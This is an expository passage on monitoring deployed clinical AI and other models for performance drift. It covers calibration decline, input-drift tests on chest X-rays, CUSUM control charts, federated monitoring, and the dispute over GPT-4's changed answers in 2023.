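The target slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For instance, suppose the slope is 0.7 and patients given a 20% risk have the event 20% of the time. Then those given a 5% risk have it about 8% of the time, and those given a 50% risk have it about 40% of the time.

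A model can have a slope of 1 and still be poorly calibrated. In the first example, every prediction is too high by the same amount in log-odds, so the slope is exactly 1. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* reports a real case, in which researchers applied a score fixed in 2015 to US surveys up to 2023. The AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86 and the slope between 0.99 and 1.01, but the intercept was −0.27 in 2017 and 0.03 in 2021.

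These errors change who gets treated when doctors use a fixed risk threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of cardiovascular risk that had almost the same AUROC (0.771 and 0.776) in UK patients. At a threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while the other model selected 206 because it overestimated risk.

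### Did calibration worsen first?

Kopanitsa's results for the three phases, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| System and phase | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, validation | 0.82 (0.81 to 0.83) | 1.01 (0.97 to 1.05) | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| A, first six months | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.82) | 0.88 (0.82 to 0.94) | −0.18 (−0.24 to −0.12) |
| A, later | 0.78 (0.76 to 0.80) | 0.71 (0.65 to 0.77) | −0.36 (−0.42 to −0.30) |
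| B, validation | 0.80 (0.78 to 0.82) | 0.99 (0.93 to 1.05) | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.06) |
| B, first six months | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) | 0.86 (0.79 to 0.93) | −0.21 (−0.28 to −0.14) |
| B, later | 0.75 (0.73 to 0.77) | 0.69 (0.62 to 0.76) | −0.41 (−0.48 to −0.34) |
| C, validation | 0.84 (0.82 to 0.86) | 1.02 (0.96 to 1.08) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| C, first six months | 0.83 (0.80 to 0.85) | 0.93 (0.86 to 1.00) | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) |
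| C, later | 0.82 (0.79 to 0.84) | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.92) | −0.17 (−0.23 to −0.11) |
| D, validation | 0.86 (0.84 to 0.88) | 1.03 (0.97 to 1.09) | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.04) |
| D, first six months | 0.83 (0.81 to 0.85) | 0.95 (0.88 to 1.02) | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |
| D, later | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.96) | −0.19 (−0.25 to −0.13) |

The claim fits systems A and B. Their slopes fell by 0.13 in the first six months, more than the combined margins of error for the two phases (0.07 and 0.09). Their AUROCs fell by 0.01, which is within the margin, and did not clearly decline until later, so a hospital that tracked AUROC alone would have seen no sign of trouble in those six months.

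System C's calibration also worsened, while its AUROC never fell by more than chance could explain. System D is the exception. In its first six months, its AUROC fell by 0.03, about the margin of error, and its calibration slope fell by 0.08, slightly less than the margin of error for the slope. By the later phase, D had lost 19% of its AUROC above 0.5, the level expected by chance, but only 14% of its slope.

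Kopanitsa repeated the comparison with shorter and longer definitions of early use, averaging the changes across the four systems:

| Early phase | Change in slope | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | −0.08 (−0.11 to −0.05) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| First 6 months | −0.11 (−0.14 to −0.08) | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) |
| First 9 months | −0.14 (−0.18 to −0.10) | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.01) |

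The direction is the same each time, and it did not change when the monthly analysis used different time windows. But the averages don't establish that calibration began to fall before AUROC. The same pattern would appear if both began to decline on the same day but the decline in AUROC were harder to detect. Either way, calibration is the more useful warning sign for systems like A and B.

The direction of the calibration errors is uncertain because Kopanitsa doesn't specify how the study estimated the intercept. Some analysts hold the slope at 1, and others estimate the slope and intercept together. If the slope was held at 1, system A's later intercept of −0.36 means that its predictions were too high on average. If the two were estimated together, patients given a risk below about 22% had the event more often than predicted. This group would probably include most patients, since only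 about 9% of system A's predictions preceded a transfer to intensive care. A hospital would need to know which method the study used before it adjusted a threshold.

### Decline over time or a different data feed

Part of the gap may have existed from the first day. If the slope had started at its validation value and fallen steadily, its average fall over the first three months would have been a third of the fall over nine months, or about 0.05. The reported fall was 0.08, although its confidence interval includes 0.05. A gap on the first day would suggest a difference between the validation data and the live data rather than drift.

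Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found a way to separate these causes. They studied a University of Michigan model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals. The researchers had validated the model on data from a research database, which receives records after a delay and more processing. In live use, it ran on a faster feed. After a year they extracted the same patients' data again from the research database, which gave them three sets of results:

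| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows compare different periods using the same data source, and the last two compare data sources over the same period. The AUROC rose by 0.005 between the two periods and fell by 0.016 with the live feed, so the data feed accounts for the whole decline. That decline was small enough to be due to chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Nearly all of its increase occurred between the two periods.

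The Brier result is weak evidence about calibration in ordinary use, because the model's outputs were never realistic probabilities. Only 0.7% of the hospital stays in 2020–21 involved the infection, and a forecast of 0.7% for every patient would have had a Brier score of 0.007.

Comparing individual predictions helped the researchers find specific faults. Scores based on the two data sources differed by more than 0.5 for 46 hospital stays, and in 41 of these the live feed had failed on many days. In the first half of the study, replacing the live feed's medication histories with those from the research database raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. Kopanitsa's study has no second data source of this kind, so its results can't be used to distinguish a faulty feed from a change in the hospital.

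### Missing inputs as an early warning

In systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms staff had not yet completed. Missing inputs increased less in C and D, where they involved late laboratory results and incomplete measurements from scans. A model that treats missing values as normal can give a sick patient a low score when a result is missing. More of the patients with low scores then have the event, which pushes the calibration slope below 1.

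Kopanitsa tested whether missing or late inputs in one month were associated with worse performance one or two months later. The paper reports that the input problems still came before the worse performance when any one system was left out, but it gives no coefficients for these delayed effects. Elsewhere it says the signals preceded calibration drift or developed alongside it.

A signal that changes at the same time as calibration can still give useful warning, because labels arrive late. For system C, a hospital can count March's missing inputs on 1 April, but the last labels for March may not arrive until late May. The count could therefore reveal a problem about eight weeks before a full calibration check. For system A, the advantage is only a few days.

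The signals were weakest in C and D, where they would save the most time. Missing inputs were about half as strongly associated with calibration in C and D as in A and B, and late data had no clear association with it in C. For system D, the best signal was a change in which inputs were available. Like statistical tests on the input values, these signals can't measure how wrong the predictions have become, and Kopanitsa recommends using them to start an investigation and outcomes to confirm it later.

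### Workflow or patient mix?

To compare possible causes, Kopanitsa fitted regressions of this form, in which each observation is one system in one period:

calibration slope = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × population indicators + β₃ × workflow indicators + u + ε

The population indicators describe the patients and how often the outcome occurs. The workflow indicators include missing inputs, late data and changes in the available inputs. The term u allows each system its own average, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Kopanitsa also fitted a separate regression for each system and put the indicators on a common scale. A coefficient of −0.4 therefore means that an increase of one standard deviation in the indicator is associated with a slope 0.4 standard deviations lower.

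For missing inputs, the coefficient ranged from −0.21 (−0.34 to −0.08) in system D to −0.42 (−0.56 to −0.29) in system A. For patient demographics, it ranged from −0.03 to −0.06, and every interval included zero. A change in how often the outcome occurred had a modest association in systems A and B (−0.18 and −0.16). When Kopanitsa left out each system in turn, the workflow indicators explained a further 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, and the population indicators a further 5% to 7%.

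The patient mix hardly changed in this study. The share of predictions followed by the outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1% in system A and between 11.5% and 12.0% in system D. These results therefore don't establish that patient mix matters less in general, or show what effect a large change would have.

Monthly data are also poor evidence of cause. Missing inputs rose while calibration fell, and any two series with steady trends will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Including time in the regression removes a straight-line trend, but not a curved trend that both series share. Neighbouring months also resemble each other, so 24 months contain less information than 24 independent measurements. Because the data were linked for each prediction, Kopanitsa could have compared predictions with complete and incomplete inputs in the same month. This would have removed the trend, though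 patients with missing results might still have differed from the rest in other ways.

The confidence intervals in the phase results also deserve some caution, because they are about as wide for system A as for system D, which made one-eighteenth as many predictions, and Kopanitsa doesn't explain why. Since the systems are anonymous, outsiders can't match a decline to a particular software upgrade or new form. Kopanitsa describes the work as "a conceptual and methodological contribution" and warns against treating its rates of decline as universal.

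Clinicians had access to all four systems' outputs, so successful treatment could also have made the models look worse, as with the sepsis alerts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* explains that this can lower a beneficial model's measured ability to rank patients, as well as its calibration. Kopanitsa did not model the effect, but it is unlikely to be the main cause in system A, because prevention should have reduced transfers to intensive care and their rate barely changed. How staff responded to alerts also had no clear association with calibration in A or B.

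A much larger study suggests that changes in patients and their outcomes can matter a great deal. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, examined a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. They applied the same version to 27.8 million yearly records of 7.2 million veterans. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalised or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The AUROC was stable, but calibration worsened among the patients at highest risk.

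Most of the fall in the 18.3% figure occurred because the event became about a fifth less common among all the veterans, while the model flagged the same share of patients each year and still caught about 48% of the events. About two-thirds of the fall came between the scores of December 2018 and December 2019, although Kolla and colleagues emphasise the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers measured outcomes for the December 2019 scores in March 2020, so most of that 90-day period came before the pandemic disrupted US hospitals. The inputs that changed most included telephone consultations, office visits and hospital admissions, which could count as changes in either patients or workflow.

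### Models that kept their accuracy

A model's performance does not always decline over time. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained six models to predict sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, then tested them on three or four later years of data. No model's AUROC changed significantly. Calibration shifted for sepsis at both hospitals and for delirium at one, but not for kidney injury. The researchers suspect the labels caused these shifts, because they identified sepsis and delirium from discharge codes and kidney injury from laboratory criteria. A change in coding habits could make calibration appear worse even if the model was as good as before.

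The study simulated deployment with stored records and scored patients at the end of their stay, when the records were largely complete. The models therefore avoided the late and missing inputs that Kopanitsa associates with decline. This fits Kopanitsa's explanation but is a weak test of it, because the hospitals and models also differed. In an earlier comparison by the same group, live use reduced the average AUROC by only 0.006.

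Cabanillas Silva and colleagues also found no significant loss of clinical benefit when they weighed correct alerts against false ones. Staff might still have noticed a difference, because at one hospital the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at about 1.7%.

When only calibration has shifted, a hospital can often correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models from 2014 to 2023 and updated them whenever monitoring detected poor calibration. The updates stabilised the calibration of the death and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy. The readmission model regained both calibration and accuracy after six updates.

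## Chest X-ray AI during COVID-19: detecting changed inputs without labels

A hospital needs labels to calculate AUROC or calibration for an AI system that reads chest X-rays, so it must either pay radiologists to label images or extract labels from their written reports. The images are available immediately, so the hospital can check for input drift without labels by comparing this month's images with an earlier month's. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 to test this approach in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. Their drift test detected the pandemic's effect on the images, while the classifier's average accuracy barely changed.

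### The pandemic as a natural experiment

The study covers 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The classifier is a neural network that estimates the probability of each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia, in each image. The researchers started with a publicly available version and trained it further on 10,000 of the hospital's images from early 2016. They used a program that extracts findings from radiologists' reports to produce the labels.

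COVID-19 changed the images in two ways. Hazy patches in both lungs, uncommon before, became frequent from March 2020, and fewer patients came to hospital with other illnesses. Radiologists could see both changes, so the researchers knew when the drift began, which is rare in deployed systems. But because the changes happened at the same time, the experiment can't show which one a detector responded to.

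To imitate routine monitoring, Kore and colleagues drew 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the two. They then moved both periods forward. When too few patients came in during a period, they lengthened it until it held 500 images.

An X-ray has too many pixels to compare directly, so each of the three detectors first reduced it to a shorter list of numbers:

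- The image-based detector used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them, to turn each X-ray into 512 numbers.
- The output-based detector used the classifier's own 14 probabilities.
- The combined detector joined the two lists.

### How to compare two periods

With a single variable, such as patients' ages, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a common choice. For every age z, an analyst calculates the share of patients aged z or younger in each period, F₁(z) and F₂(z). The KS statistic is the largest gap between them:

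D = max |F₁(z) − F₂(z)|

Suppose the largest gap is at age 60, with 45% of patients aged 60 or younger in the earlier period and 35% in the later one, so D is 0.10. With n patients in each period and no real change, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. That limit is 0.086 for 500 patients per period and 0.136 for 200, so a D of 0.10 counts as evidence of drift with 500 patients per period but not with 200.

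Kore and colleagues used a different test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole lists of numbers at once. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, set out the steps. The analyst measures how similar two images x and y are with exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity fades, and Rabanser and colleagues used the median distance between images. Then:

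MMD² = average similarity within the earlier period + average similarity within the later period − 2 × average similarity between the periods

If those averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.58, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.16 = 0.06. Without drift, images from different periods should be about as similar as images from the same period, so the result should be close to zero.

The analyst uses a permutation test to judge whether 0.06 is large. They mix all 1,000 images, split them at random into two groups of 500 and recalculate MMD², perhaps 999 times. If 19 of the random splits give a value of at least 0.06, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the analyst would report drift.

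An analyst could instead run a separate KS test on each of the classifier's 14 outputs, but, as with slices of the data, more tests mean more false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so an output counts as changed only if its p-value is below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the outputs are related. When they are correlated, as findings on the same X-ray are, the correction is stricter than necessary and misses more real changes.

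MMD avoids this problem by testing all the variables together, but it doesn't correct for repeated testing over time. Kore and colleagues applied no correction for multiple comparisons, so a single p-value slightly below 0.05 in their pandemic series would be weak evidence.

### Steady accuracy, changed images

The AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed about the same through the first wave. The combined detector picked up both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, each after a delay. Some delay is unavoidable with 30-day periods, because a period that begins in late February contains few COVID-19 patients.

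The moving baseline probably explains why the detector responded to both the start and the end. Once the earlier period also contained pandemic images, the two periods resembled each other again. This design is good for dating a sudden change, but it could miss a slow drift because each month would look much like the one before. With a fixed baseline from 2019, slow changes would accumulate, but the detector might also raise an alarm every winter.

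The steady AUROC shows only that the classifier still ranked images about as well for its 14 findings. COVID-19 was not one of them, because the classifier was trained on images taken in 2016. The AUROC was also calculated from labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. If radiologists changed how they wrote reports during the pandemic, the program's errors may have changed too.

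Kore and colleagues also created artificial drift by taking two samples of 4,000 images and replacing between 5% and 50% of the later sample with images from one group, such as men or inpatients. Drift was easier to detect when the changes or the samples were larger. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined detector's p-value fell below 0.05 once 40% of the later sample had been replaced with images of men. If half the patients were originally men, that would raise their share to 70%. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000. The detector picked up COVID-19 with only 500 images per period, so the pandemic must have altered the images far more than a change in the balance of men and women would.

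The detector's sensitivity also depended on which patients were added. Replacing 5% of the sample was enough for detection when the added patients were aged 18 to 35, but it took 30% when they were over 65 or inpatients. Part of the difference comes from the groups' starting shares. Young adults made up 6% of patients, so the 5% replacement nearly doubled their share, to 11%. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, and the 30% replacement raised this to 73%. The detector was still less sensitive to older patients, since their share rose by 11 points, compared with 5 for young adults.

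The detector was more sensitive to increases in inpatients (57% of patients) than in outpatients (19%), although Kore and colleagues first suspected that increases in rare groups are easier to detect. The reason may be that images from some groups vary more. When the detector raises no alarm, a hospital can't assume that all its patients are equally protected.

### Why a drift alarm is not proof of degradation

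Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, produced drift that could not affect a classifier's outputs. The last layer of a typical image classifier computes each output as a sum of many internal numbers, each multiplied by a fixed weight. If an output were simply a + b, adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b would change both numbers but not the output. The researchers made changes of this kind to the 1,024 internal numbers of two chest X-ray classifiers. A test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs correctly raised none.

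They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness. The test on internal numbers detected 97% of the changes, and the test on outputs detected 52%. Three measures based on outputs predicted one kind of harm, increases in the Brier score, better than simple baselines did, but the measures based on internal numbers did not. For another kind, losses of AUROC, one of the measures based on internal numbers came closest.

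These alterations were made in software and weren't real hospital drift. The two classifiers also had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 the researchers had set beforehand. The main result doesn't depend on those weak classifiers, because it recurred in two other networks with AUROCs of about 0.77.

A harmless alarm also occurred in real use. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, monitors the inputs of a model that predicts hospitalisation. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), in mid-2023 the monitor detected a shift in the results of a blood test for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases. Investigators traced the shift to a new testing kit Clalit had adopted in March. They reran the model with and without a correction for the kit and concluded that such a shift could have affected the risk score if the model had given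 the test more weight.

Other changes in laboratory practice do appear to harm model performance. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the X-ray study, examined a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals. When one hospital changed how often it ordered two common blood tests, the detector raised an alarm, and the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. An upgrade to a third test at two other hospitals caused no detectable drift. The size of the fall is uncertain because the published margin of error reflects only the variation across five retrainings of the model, not the uncertainty due to the number of patients.

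Subasri and colleagues also found that the choice of period can hide a shift. Their detector found none when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but it found one in April 2020 when they used 14-day periods.

### Why steady average accuracy is not proof that nothing changed

When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more. Tracking every finding separately would make monitoring more sensitive, but each score would be based on fewer cases and produce more false alarms.

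The way a hospital selects cases for labelling can also hide a decline in accuracy. Suppose a model is 92% accurate for men and 80% for women, and 90% of patients are men. Each month, radiologists label 90 images of men and 10 of women, so the model's expected accuracy on the labelled images is 90.8%. If the share of women then rises to 90%, the model's true accuracy falls to 81.2%, but its expected accuracy on the labelled images stays at 90.8% if radiologists keep labelling 90 men and 10 women. Kore and colleagues give a similar example and recommend updating the sample when drift tests detect a change.

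After an alarm, someone still has to label some cases. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, then labelling the images it most confidently identifies as new. If the original model does badly on those, the drift may be harmful. This method requires fewer labels, but the selected images are the least typical, so the result doesn't estimate overall accuracy as a random sample would. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the images an AI system has called normal, which would also catch errors that occur without drift. Some organisations include the drift score in a formal decision rule, as in the AEGIS framework for medical AI.

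### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms with weekly KS tests, other statistical comparisons and control charts, which plot one number over time with limits for normal variation. In two cases, an algorithm's weekly number of runs fell to zero. In one of them, the text description attached to the scans had changed, so the software no longer sent them to the algorithm. A drift test would have had no images to compare, so the warning came from the absence of data, as with the missing inputs in Kopanitsa's study.

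An ordinary control chart judges each week separately and is slow to detect a small, lasting change. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is the value in week t, such as the share of X-rays the system marks as pneumonia, and m is its normal mean. The chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the allowance k pulls the sum down in normal weeks, so that it doesn't wander upwards by chance, and that the reset to zero prevents a long run of low values from masking a later rise. The best k is half the shift the hospital wants to detect.

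If the analyst standardises the weekly values by subtracting their normal mean and dividing by their normal standard deviation, m becomes 0. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, k is then 0.5. With h = 4, an invented series in which the mean rises by about one standard deviation from week 1 gives:

| Week | x(t) | x(t) − 0.5 | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
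| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.6 (alarm) |

No single week is unusual, since all the values are within two standard deviations of normal. The chart also gives a rough date for the change, which is the week after S was last at zero. Here that is week 2, one week after the actual change but close enough to help an analyst search the record of changes.

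The limit h determines both how long a real shift goes unnoticed and how often the chart raises an alarm for nothing. The statistical software company SAS publishes the averages for k = 0.5:

| Limit h | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 |

Lowering h from 4 to 3 shortens detection by two weeks but makes false alarms nearly three times as frequent. The better choice depends on how much harm the fault could do in those two weeks and how much work an investigation takes. Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. With h = 4, detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 27 weeks on average.

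The table is for a chart that detects only increases. Adding a second chart for decreases halves the time between false alarms, to 168 weeks at h = 4. A hospital with 20 independent one-way charts would have a false alarm about every 17 weeks.

CUSUM detects small shifts sooner than an ordinary chart, which raises an alarm when a single value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the ordinary chart with a two-way CUSUM at h = 5. The ordinary chart takes 44 weeks on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while CUSUM takes about 10 and raises fewer false alarms. For a shift of three standard deviations, the ordinary chart is slightly faster (2.0 weeks compared with 2.6), so many organisations use both.

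All these averages assume that the weeks are independent. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to give one false alarm in 200 observations gives one in 38 when each value has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one. Pneumonia levels are likely to be correlated from week to week, because outbreaks of respiratory infection last for weeks. The usual remedy is to predict each week's value from the normal pattern and chart the prediction errors instead.

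### FAMOS: monitoring two NHS trusts without pooling patient data

One hospital may take months to collect enough images for a test sensitive to small changes, and privacy rules make it difficult to combine images from several hospitals. The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) analyses images inside each hospital and shares only summary results. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. Two commercial AI products processed 898 stored chest X-rays at one site and 564 at the other. Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

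The service monitored images, AI outputs and how often human readers agreed with the AI. It condensed each X-ray into 27 numbers and flagged X-rays whose numbers were far from the average. At site 1, it flagged 78 of the 898 images, or 8.7%. The researchers derived the threshold from these same images, using a method designed to flag a little under 10% of them, so this figure is not evidence of drift. They report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality issues, such as poor positioning. However, their breakdown covers only 66 images, or 85% of the 78, and they give no comparable figure for unflagged images.

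FAMOS monitored the AI's outputs with a form of CUSUM that adjusts for each patient's age and sex. A model fitted to early cases estimates the probability that the AI will report a given finding. One chart adds up the evidence that the odds of a report have doubled, and another does the same for halved odds. For a patient with an expected probability of 10%, a positive output adds 0.60 to the chart for doubled odds and a negative output subtracts 0.10. The sum tends to fall if the AI reports the finding in 10% of such patients, as expected, but climbs to the limit if the AI reports it much more often.

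Most charts stayed within their limits. One product reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two abnormalities of the aorta less often. The other reported more masses in the centre of the chest than expected. Neither vendor updated its product during the study. Luis and colleagues set each chart's risk of a false alarm at about 5% and did not correct for the number of charts, so 80 charts would produce about four false alarms. They acknowledge that some signals may be chance findings.

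Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's results for 180 X-rays over ten sessions in three months. Agreement with the AI was stable at site 1. At site 2, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted model. The readers may have begun to accept the AI's answers too readily, or they may have learned when to trust it. Without the correct answers for the X-rays, the study can't distinguish the two. No individual reader's CUSUM chart crossed its limit. The readers at site 1 were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the task, while those at site 2 were trainee radiologists who fitted it around clinical work.

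The simulation shows that the service can run inside hospital networks, but not how well it detects faults. The researchers introduced no known fault, and they selected X-rays to represent particular groups instead of using an ordinary sequence of patients. Some of the FAMOS researchers also work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* included known changes. In a simulation of 100 images a day for 60 days, its method detected a switch from adults' to children's X-rays, although such a large change is easy to detect.

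The comparison between institutions was also incomplete. The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract site 2's data after that, so the results for images and outputs come from site 1 alone. Luis and colleagues recommend longer storage and automatic extraction. A 30-day limit would be a problem even if no data were lost by accident, because a CUSUM chart that takes eight weeks to raise an alarm would do so after the platform had deleted the data from the start of the shift.

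## ChatGPT retested after three months: when a lower score does not mean lower ability

Companies often build products on a large language model that a provider such as OpenAI runs and can change without telling them. Their software sends text to the model through an application programming interface (API) and receives its answer. Customers can check for changes by asking the model the same questions at intervals and comparing the scores. In July 2023, a test of this kind suggested that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had lost almost all its ability to recognise prime numbers within three months, but most of the fall in its score was due to the choice of questions.

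### The March and June versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT. The researchers gave both versions of each model the same prompts. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0.1 so that the answers would vary little. Because OpenAI had labelled the versions by date, the study could measure the effects of known updates without having to detect hidden ones.

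The first version of the paper covered four tasks. In one, the researchers asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told each model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. In another, they asked for short programs, and the share of GPT-4's programs that worked without editing fell from 52% to 10%. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions and did slightly better on visual puzzles. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was becoming stupider.

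### A test made only of primes

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model could therefore get a perfect score by giving the same answer every time:

| Model's habit | Score on 500 primes | Score on 500 primes and 500 composites |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers "not prime" | 0% | 50% |

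If an update changed a model from calling every number prime to calling every number composite (having divisors other than 1 and itself), its score on a test containing only primes would fall by 100 percentage points, although neither version could tell primes from composites.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Even when the March GPT-4 listed the divisors it needed to try, it usually gave a conclusion without doing the divisions.

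They explained the result by distinguishing capability from behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat for an update. Updates instead use fine-tuning, a cheaper kind of training that affects which capabilities the model uses for a given prompt. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that later fine-tuning data might have contained fewer primes, which would have changed GPT-4's default answer.

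### The researchers' reply

Chen and colleagues replied in August 2023 with an expanded study, which added 500 composites to the prime test and four new tasks. GPT-4's accuracy on the balanced test fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Their breakdown of the answers gives the accuracy for each kind of number:

| Version | Primes | Composites | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
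| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

The scores on primes match the first version of the paper except for GPT-3.5 in March, where 14.8% is twice the earlier figure.

GPT-4 could appear to have improved or declined, depending on the test's mix of primes and composites. On composites alone, the June version scored 29 points higher than the March version. About 11% of the whole numbers in the test's range, 1,000 to 20,000, are prime. On a random sample from that range, the June version would score about 89% and the March version 73%, but a model that always answered "not prime" would also score 89%.

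A simple way to remove the effect of habit is to add the accuracy on primes to the accuracy on composites and subtract 100, so that any model that always gives the same answer scores 0. GPT-4 scored 68 in March and 2 in June, so its answers distinguished primes from composites fairly well in March and hardly at all in June.

This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who judged all the versions equally bad, but their composites were probably harder. To rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit, they chose only products of two primes above 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from all the composites in the range, of which about 95% have a factor below 30 and more than half are even. The March GPT-4 could apparently recognise many of the easy composites but few of the hard ones.

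The expanded study also helps explain the loss. The March version of GPT-4 wrote an average of 638 characters per answer, while the June version wrote four because it did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Without that instruction, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. The instruction had therefore added 24 points to the March score and nothing to the June score.

The same thing happened when GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the instruction but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it. Most of the decline in both tasks therefore happened because GPT-4 no longer wrote out its reasoning.

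Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still maintained in October that there was no evidence of lost capability and that users just needed slightly different prompts to elicit it. Settling this would require finding a prompt that makes the June version write out its steps, then comparing its accuracy with the March version's.

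The two sides agreed on more than the headlines suggested. Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general, and told Fortune (2023) that the main message was that models drift and need continuous monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a change in behaviour can break a product even if the model's capabilities are intact.

### Programs that failed because of their formatting

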